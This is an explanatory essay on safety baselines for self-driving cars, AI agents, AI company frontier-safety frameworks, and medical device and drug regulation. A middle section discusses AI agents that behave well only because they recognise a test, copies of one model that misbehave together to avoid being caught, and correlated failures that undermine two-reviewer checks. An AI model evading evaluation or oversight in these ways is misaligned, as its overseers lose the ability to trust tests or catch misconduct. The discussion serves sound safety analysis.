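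The gap between the average driver's crash rate and a careful driver's depends on how much of the danger comes from a few people. Suppose careful drivers do 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while reckless drivers do the other 10% and have ten per million. The average is then 1.9, so a self-driving car that only matches the average crashes almost twice as often as a careful driver. A car with 68% fewer crashes than average has about 0.6 per million miles, which is also better than the careful driver. But if reckless drivers crash 25 times as often as careful ones, the average is 3.4, and a car with 68% fewer crashes has about 1.1, slightly more than a careful driver.

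Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first aim compares the vehicles with a human reference, and the second compares roads with and without them. A car that replaced drunk drivers could meet the second aim but fail the first if it were less safe than a careful and competent driver.

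Police databases don't identify careful drivers, but a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation offers one way to test a system against such a driver. UNECE writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, and its Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation's guidance models a "competent and careful" driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, that driver covers about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The system should stop in time whenever the model driver would have, but if another car cuts in so sharply that the model driver would crash too, the guidance treats the collision as unpreventable.

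Engineers can run a model driver as the reference, just as they can run an older language model. Testers can simulate thousands of dangerous cut-ins and compare the car with the model driver in each, without waiting for real accidents. But they can test only the situations someone has thought to simulate, whereas crash records, though imprecise and slow to accumulate, include failures that nobody imagined.

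### A better average with new victims

Driverless cars could lower the average risk of death and still raise the risk for some people. For this reason, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later writing that fewer deaths overall are not enough. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Pedestrians would face more risk without having agreed to it, and they would not benefit from the occupants being safer. Koopman also objects to excusing a driverless car's negligence in a particular case because its fleet is safe on average, since human drivers are not excused in this way.

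Machines can also fail in ways that people rarely do. In 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues list this as one of two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

The available figures for Waymo don't show a shift of harm onto people outside cars. In its latest data, injury crashes are 93% below the benchmark for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. These percentages are based on many more crashes than the three cyclist crashes in the IIHS sample, but they come from the company. More specific groups, such as children near schools or wheelchair users, have too few crashes to compare, and the benchmark data often don't identify them.

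The reply to Koopman is that waiting also leads to deaths. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the toll of human driving. If human drivers cause 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles and driverless cars cause half as many, then about 67 more people die for every 10 billion miles that humans drive in the meantime.

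That argument depends on the car being safer, and showing this from deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. Expanding gradually helps because a small fleet would reveal a very dangerous car early. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would be expected to kill someone within about 9 million miles. But a small fleet wouldn't reveal a car that is 20% worse than human drivers, or one that is safer on average but more dangerous for cyclists.

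One standard can account for both Koopman's objection and the harm caused by delay. A regulator could require a clear reduction in total harm and also set a non-inferiority margin for each group it can identify. The margins for small groups would have to be wide at first, or no fleet could meet them, but the regulator could tighten them as the miles accumulate. Until then, someone has to decide how much uncertainty about the risk to cyclists is acceptable in return for a large reduction in harm to car passengers, and crash data can't settle that.

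### AI agents in place of human staff

Developers face the same comparison when they give AI agents jobs in which the main worry is deliberate misconduct. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer asks when a developer could hand over safety research to AI agents and let them manage the risks of later systems. His standard is that the agents should be about as capable as the human experts they replace and at least as trustworthy.

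Comparing AI agents with human researchers is attractive because nobody has to prove the agents perfectly safe. If the humans would otherwise do the same work with the same chance of disaster, replacing them with equally able and trustworthy agents adds no risk, and the agents may work much faster. But if the humans were likely to fail at the task, agents that match them are likely to fail too.

A developer could compare the trustworthiness of agents and people by putting both in the same tempting situations. For example, they might leave an administrator's password in a shared file and record who uses it. Agents are easier to test in one way, because a developer can run an agent through 3,000 such situations, which no employer could do with a job applicant. If the agent never misbehaves, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct in situations like these is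 below 0.1%.

The phrase "situations like these" is a problem because an agent that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. In that case, 3,000 clean results are little better evidence than one. People also behave better in interviews than at work, but employers know from long experience how much better, and they know what deters most employees from misbehaving once hired, such as concern for their careers or fear of prison. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. Clymer's argument also requires the agents to stay trustworthy until they finish the work, which may involve months of activity unlike anything in the test.

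The human side of the comparison is hardly better known. Employers don't know how often trusted engineers would abuse a password if they were sure nobody was watching, because successful abuse stays hidden. Employers also observe people only within an institution, where colleagues check their work and their hours are limited. An agent that matches a person's character but works around the clock on a thousand tasks doesn't work under the same conditions.

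### A thousand people and a thousand copies

A workforce of AI agents can carry a very different risk from a human workforce, even if each agent is as trustworthy as each person. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people who make decisions independently, each with a 0.1% chance of serious misconduct in a given year. It then replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, each with the same 0.1% chance. In the extreme case, anything that causes one copy to misbehave causes all 1,000 to misbehave.

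| Outcome in a year | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies that all act alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number who misbehave | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten or more do | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all do | 10^−3000 | 0.1% |

If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of misbehaving, the chance that they all misbehave is 0.001^1000, or 10^−3000. For 1,000 copies of an AI agent with the same individual chance, it can be as high as 0.1%, because the copies may all misbehave together. Testing each worker's trustworthiness individually would not reveal this difference.

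If harm adds up in proportion to the number of offenders, the two are equally bad on average, and the copies give the company more years without an incident. The copies are worse when harm grows faster than the number of offenders. A company that can survive one corrupt engineer in most years may not survive 1,000 at once, because nobody is left to notice, raise the alarm or repair the damage.

Failures of real copies wouldn't be perfectly correlated, because the copies work on different tasks and read different documents, and a trigger in one conversation may never appear in another. But even if only half of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in the latest round of training, the chance that all the copies fail together is still about 0.05%, or one year in 2,000.

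Shared flaws also have an advantage. A company that catches one employee taking bribes learns little about the others. But if it finds that one copy of an AI agent misbehaves under some condition, it knows to expect the same of every copy, and a single correction can reach them all. This only works if the flaw first appears on a small scale, which it would not if each copy misbehaved only when it judged that the whole workforce could succeed by misbehaving together.

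Correlated errors most weaken safeguards that rely on a second opinion. Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous step. If each person would wrongly approve it once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both would do so once in a million. Two copies of an AI agent with the same error rate could make the same mistakes and both wrongly approve it once in 1,000 cases, so the second approval might add no protection. To restore the original protection with copies alone, the developer would have to reduce each copy's failure rate to one in a million.

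Using a different model as the reviewer helps to the extent that the two models fail for different reasons. If the first model fails once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer also fails in one in ten of those, both fail once in 10,000 cases. That is a tenth of the rate for two copies of the same model, but 100 times the rate for two independent people.

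## Company policies and laws that choose the baseline

A model can look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but harmless compared with a rival's latest release. Leading AI companies set the comparison in their safety frameworks, which list the capabilities a company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025, at least six of which take competitors' models into account. The brief, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, is mostly about how a company may weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

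### Six companies' clauses

The table summarises the clauses as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | Comparison | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, and will press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on several conditions |
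| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Google may adjust the security level |
| Meta | The threat would exist without this particular model | The model doesn't count as "critical" |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | The model may rate as less dangerous |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools already give similar help | The model may not reach the danger threshold |

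Anthropic has since replaced its clause. Google marked its announcement of the framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) as updated in April 2026, so its wording may have changed too.

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the comparison affects how well the company protects a model it already considers dangerous. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, it affects whether the model counts as dangerous at all, so a favourable comparison can mean that the company never considers safeguards. Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. A model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each release a model that is sufficient for an attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

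Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but recommend that nobody accept competitors' models as the baseline without much more analysis and public discussion. Other industries rarely use this baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation has a relative rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, but its reference is a good existing system, because a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

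### What a company has to get right

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their clauses in any detail, and both argued that weaker safeguards would add little to the total risk in these circumstances. That argument holds only if the company is right that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would make little difference.

A model's danger is hard to judge, even for its developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that requires them. A rival's safeguards are also hard to assess, because some are secret and others don't show in the model's behaviour. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, it has only a 51% chance of being right on all of them. Its errors are probably also biased,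 since competitive pressure may lead it to overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's.

Whether lowering safeguards changes the total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the risk to stay the same: attackers know about the rival's model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 attackers could succeed with an unprotected model, but only 60 of them know about the rival's model and can run it. If a better-known company removes the safeguards from an equally capable model, the other 40 can succeed too, and the number of successful attackers rises by two-thirds.

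The number of accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year. A larger company has 90 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate at one in 10 million.

| | Rival | Larger company | Total harmed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger company keeps its safeguards | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Larger company lowers them to the rival's level | 10 | 90 | 100 |

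After the change, the larger company's chatbot is exactly as safe per user as its rival's, but the total harm is more than five times as high. Williams and colleagues expect the argument to be even weaker for loss of control over AI systems. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two together can have almost a 2% chance, or more if they help each other.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the adjustment has to meet three conditions:

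- It "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The clause is stricter than the other companies' clauses, but its last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than a rival's, is a weak limit on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of 100 attackers and a rival's stopped none, OpenAI could lower its safeguards until they stopped only five and still meet the condition.

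The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, but OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". This is like claiming non-inferiority in a drug trial without setting a margin. The condition does include harm from every developer's models, so it would count the 40 attackers who couldn't have used the rival's model.

Competitors' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including "the baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply here, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

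In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement's description of that threshold matches the 2025 text, whose competitor clause applies to Critical models as well as High ones.

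OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting EU and Californian law, has no competitor clause, so a rival's recklessness doesn't justify accepting more risk. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards, though the document doesn't put a number on acceptable risk. It also covers much smaller disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

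### Fixed and marginal standards

A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the first table, described two standards a company can choose between. One is a fixed historical standard, such as the risk in 2023. The other is a marginal standard, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already possible. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it may hold back a company whose rivals are less strict, and it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. A marginal standard adapts to such changes, but it also adapts when an irresponsible developer makes the world more dangerous, and it may allow risk to build up over many releases.

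Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, a 9% chance with the riskiest models already available, and a 10% chance with a new model. A company treats an increase of three percentage points as meaningful.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Increase | Meaningful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-AI (tools of 2021) | 5% | 5 points | Yes |
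| Post-AI (riskiest available models) | 9% | 1 point | No |

Comparison with the first baseline shows how dangerous it is for a beginner to have the model, while comparison with the second shows how much this release changes the risk. Neither gives an absolute guarantee of safety, but a company that fixes its baseline prevents its rivals from changing it.

Companies mix fixed baselines with ones that change as competitors release models. OpenAI decides whether a model reaches its High threshold in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, but takes competitors' models into account when setting safeguards. A model can therefore reach the High threshold and still get weaker safeguards because a rival's model is also dangerous.

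Companies can also use similar wording for different baselines. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta also looks for "net new" outcomes but counts other frontier models as existing tools. An attack that only became possible with last year's AI models could therefore be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

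The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. One option it mentions is for developers to be at least as strict as the current ecosystem and share enough information for others to do the same. This would keep any single company from being less strict than the rest, but all of them could still be too lax.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic has made more use of comparisons with competitors in each major version of its policy. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in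 risk attributable to us would be small".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The difference matters most for advanced capabilities. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team couldn't reliably bypass the safeguards or use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to make policy recommendations for detecting such threats. The baseline for this capability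 threshold is still fixed at what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. For each threat, it has to discuss the absolute risk left after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. These commitments don't require Anthropic to keep the absolute risk below a fixed level.

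If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small share to justify going ahead, the report has to cover four more topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how this comparison affected the decision
- the benefits of continuing
- what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation

When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The argument doesn't trigger an outside review, which Anthropic requires only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information an outside researcher would need, or if the trust asks for one.

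An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it is associated with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

| Situation | Evidence required | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
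| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it works significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

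In the second situation, Anthropic compares itself with developers who can each argue that their risk is contained. Those arguments provide the bound on the reference's risk that a relative commitment lacks on its own, so the commitment can support a conclusion about absolute risk.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic makes no firm commitment to delay in such a race. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

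The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic lacks information about its rivals. Under the previous policy, strict safeguards were the default, and Anthropic could relax them only if it had reason to believe a rival was less careful. Now the strict commitments apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so uncertainty about rivals leaves the commitment to delay without effect. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

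### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can comply by following a voluntary code. Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer has fewer obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

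According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one of these obligations is to have outside evaluators test models. Developers can claim an exemption if they show that a model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The comparison is based partly on benchmark results. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. Every six months, OpenAI also uses the provision to decide whether it needs to update its safety report on its most capable models.

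Under this rule, the reference model must have been through the Code's own process, which gives some grounds for believing that its risk is acceptable. A careless rival's model doesn't qualify merely because it is on the market. The developer also benefits less than it would under a competitor clause, because it does less testing and publishing but doesn't get permission to weaken its safeguards.

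The main danger is that the comparison replaces the outside evaluation that could have shown the comparison was wrong. If the benchmarks miss a dangerous difference between two models, an outside evaluator might find it, but the exemption means nobody has to hire one.

The Code may still allow some comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues read it as permitting developers to consider openly available models when they decide how well to protect their own against theft. This makes sense if the open model is equally capable, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can already download. They find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for safety risks.

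### The argument against acting alone

Companies that use competitor baselines have two main arguments. One is that a safeguard may achieve little if only one company adopts it. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them, and OpenAI argues that a careless rival limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. The other argument is that careful developers would lose influence if they paused while others continued. Anthropic fears that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

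The argument about influence justifies continuing to develop models more than it justifies weakening safeguards. A company can stay at the frontier and still use every safeguard that doesn't slow it down much. Some safeguards take a lot of compute, though. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

A simple model shows when a pause could backfire. Suppose a careful and a careless developer are racing to build a very powerful system, and only the first such system can cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer wins and 20% if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 12.5%. If the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, its system's risk falls to 2%, but its chance of winning falls to 10%, so the total risk rises to 18.2%.

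Now suppose the pause might persuade the careless developer to adopt the same safeguards, so that the risk is 2% whoever wins. Pausing then reduces the total risk if the chance of persuading that developer is above about 35%. If the careful developer's system had a 15% risk without the pause instead of 5%, the chance would only need to be above about 4%. The case for staying in the race therefore depends on how much safer the careful developer is, and each company has an incentive to overestimate its own safety advantage.

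### The argument against marginal risk

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, rejects the whole approach. Its author is probably the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, whose forum profile links to the newsletter. The post points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If the total extinction risk were 10% and they shared it equally, each developer's share would be between 1% and 3.3%. The author doesn't think dividing the risk this way makes it acceptable.

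A commenter objected that a developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its equal share, because several developers may each be able to cause the same catastrophe alone. The table shows this for developers who each cause a catastrophe independently with the same probability.

| Risk from each developer | Total with two | Total with three | Added by the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 points |
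| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

The third developer adds about a third of the total risk when each developer's risk is small, as the post assumed. If each developer's risk is 80%, the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, because a catastrophe is almost certain without it. The author accepted the objection and added a footnote, which also mentions that developers use similar technology, so if one system fails, the others probably will too. This further reduces the risk each developer adds. But another developer may also intensify the competition and lead everyone to take more risks.

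The correction weakens the post's arithmetic but strengthens its argument about cooperation. In the last row, the three developers together create a 99.2% risk, yet each could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 points. The risk would barely fall if one developer stopped, but would disappear if all three did. A rule that judges each developer separately could therefore approve all three.

The author worries less about any one company's decision than about the comparison becoming a norm. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid the risks other developers pose, but each of those developers can say the same, and a government or an agreement among all of them could avoid those risks. Anthropic itself says the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier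 developers.

The post also compares AI developers to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. The author argues that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory does not excuse it. That is right, but a marginal comparison gives the same answer. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic and two have a 21% chance, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. An example from Williams and colleagues suits the author's purpose better. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero.

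### Factual and moral disagreements

Much of this dispute is factual. Researchers could study how many attackers would switch to a rival's model, and outside evaluators with enough access could compare companies' safeguards. It is harder to find out how competitors would respond if one company paused or lowered its safeguards, because there are few cases to learn from.

The answer depends partly on what the companies want. In a comment on the post, the author notes that if a project is dangerous enough, its developer has no reason to pursue it, even without competitors. Companies would then be in a stag hunt, where each is willing to cooperate as long as the others do. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors fits this case, and reliable inspections might be enough to make it work. If each company would prefer to continue even when the others stop, they are in a prisoner's dilemma,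 and an agreement would also need enforcement. In either case, if all the companies wait for strong evidence about their rivals, they may wait forever.

Another commenter says that people at these companies believe their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, and that they don't defend their work by saying they add only a little risk. If their belief is correct, their marginal risk is negative. The author replies that the post is about using marginal risk as an accepted standard, not about particular people's reasons.

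Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. In the last row of the table, the third developer raises the risk from 96% to 99.2%. Someone who judges an action only by the difference it makes could approve if the expected benefits outweighed those 3.2 percentage points, while someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in endangering people without their consent would object however little the developer adds. They could also disagree about a careful developer that reduces the total risk by joining the race, because it would still impose a risk of its own.

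According to Williams and colleagues, some jurisdictions would hold every asbestos mine liable for an illness that no mine could have prevented alone. They suggest that AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to the same harm. A company that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

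## What happens when each system is compared with the last

A developer can also use its own previous model as the baseline, one of the possible references for marginal risk that Williams and colleagues list. Suppose a company releases a new model only if its risk is at most 20% above its predecessor's. The first release may carry 1.2 times the original risk, the second 1.44 times, and the tenth 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times, even though every release passed its comparison. This is baseline drift, the rise in accepted risk when developers compare each new system with the previous one rather than with a fixed reference.

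If each step allows a factor λ and a margin δ, the limit after n steps is

risk(n) ≤ λ^n · risk(original) + δ · (1 + λ + … + λ^(n−1))

The table starts from a system that causes harm in 1 task in 10,000 and gives the highest accepted number of harms per 10,000 tasks.

| Releases | Each may be 20% riskier | Each may add 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 11 |
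| 20 | 38.3 | 21 |

These are limits rather than forecasts, because a new release may also be safer than the last. The limits become less certain as the chain of comparisons grows. If each of ten comparisons holds with 95% confidence, we can only guarantee that the combined conclusion holds with at least 50% confidence.

Strict parity (λ = 1 and δ = 0) would stop the drift in theory, but it is very hard to prove by testing. A system exactly as safe as its predecessor would almost always fail a test that required evidence ruling out any shortfall. Testers therefore allow a margin, which makes drift possible.

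Small steps are also hard to detect. If the original system causes harm in 1% of tasks, a tester needs about 43,000 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, to 1.2%. If the tenth release has reached 6.2%, roughly 200 tasks per system are enough to detect the difference from the original. A developer that keeps its first model available can detect accumulated drift with a much smaller test than it needs for any single step.

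### Small increases from many developers

The systems being compared can come from different companies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when developers measure marginal risk against each other's models. It finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify whether they use a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available.

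Its main concern is that, if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model could look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, each new model adds two percentage points, and developers treat an increase of three points as meaningful. No release adds a meaningful amount when measured against a post-AI baseline, but the second release is already four points above the pre-AI baseline. After ten releases the beginner's chance is 25%, and if ten companies made one release each, each company added only two points.

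The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first two would let outsiders add up the increases in risk but wouldn't limit them. The third would limit them, but no single developer controls aggregate risk, and someone has to decide in advance what level is unacceptable.

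*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits of roughly this kind. In one example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. This caps the total increase only if developers measure the rise from a fixed starting point. If they measure it from the previous release each time, the threshold is the margin δ in the formula above.

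*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk grow undetected across the industry. Williams and colleagues consider this plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. They add that risk could grow faster if one company abandons a safety norm and many others lower their safeguards at once. These arguments are based on incentives and are not yet supported by measurements of AI risk rising in this way. Medicine has a much longer record of comparing new products with old ones.

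### Chains of medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring a medical device to market by filing a 510(k) with the FDA. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning at least as safe and effective. The older device, called the predicate, may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison.

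*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains for 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but the median number of ancestors was 33, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are too low, because in 128 cases the researchers could find no information about a device's predicates. Regulators therefore often couldn't trace a new mesh back to the first one to check how much the design had changed.

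AI-enabled medical devices are now often cleared by comparison with earlier AI-enabled devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. They cited 141 different primary predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) also used AI. All but four of the 141 had themselves come through the 510(k) route, so nearly every new device was cleared as equivalent to a device that had itself been cleared as equivalent to an earlier one. Predicates cited by more than one of the 2024 devices were typically only about a year and a half old.

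A predicate may also have a rather different use from the new device. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined products for intensive care, 24 of which had 510(k) clearance. Most differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as a new AI model or a different patient group. But for three of the products, the predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image. Even if each device closely resembles its predicate, devices become less like the original over a chain of comparisons. If each device shares 90% of its relevant features with its predicate, and the changes are independent, about 48% of the original features remain after seven generations.

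*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, points out that substantial equivalence supports only the relative conclusion that a new device introduces no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or ineffective, the new device may be too. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that a manufacturer had recalled. Critics disagree about whether this weakness invalidates the whole process or only its use for high-risk and complex devices.

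The ASR hip implant, in which metal rubs against metal, shows what can happen when equivalence replaces direct evidence. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, DePuy introduced it in 2003, and two versions reached European patients under a substantial-equivalence clause. DePuy withdrew the implant in 2010. By then, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, joint registries in Australia and in England and Wales had reported unexpectedly high rates of early revision surgery.

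The failure may have come mostly from this implant's own design rather than from risk that had built up over generations of hips. Researchers have also linked revisions to how surgeons positioned the implant and to patients' sensitivity to metal. Either way, the equivalence claim didn't reveal the problem. The registries found it by counting what happened to patients, an absolute measurement, but by then people had been living with the implants for years.

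Studies of device ancestry are similarly limited as evidence because they count links in the chain and don't measure injuries. A mesh with 33 ancestors may be safer than all of them. The studies do show that long chains are routine in device regulation, so a small allowance at each step can add up.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, define biocreep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time. Drug researchers can estimate the size of each decline because a non-inferiority trial has an explicit margin.

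Researchers often set non-inferiority margins to preserve at least half of the established drug's effect. Suppose drug A beats placebo by 16 points. If each later trial bases its margin on the previous drug's effect, drug B could be acceptable with an advantage of 8 points over placebo, drug C with 4, and drug D with 2, which is only an eighth of A's effect.

This requires new drugs to be slightly worse than old ones, to replace them as comparators, and to pass their trials anyway. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models the last condition with four trials in a row. Each new treatment is worse than the one before, until the fourth is 40% less effective than the original. The model varies how many participants stick to their assigned treatment, because switching makes the two groups' results more similar. If the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 70%, and a tenth of each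 group takes the other drug, the observed cure rates are 79% and 71%, so the difference shrinks from ten points to eight.

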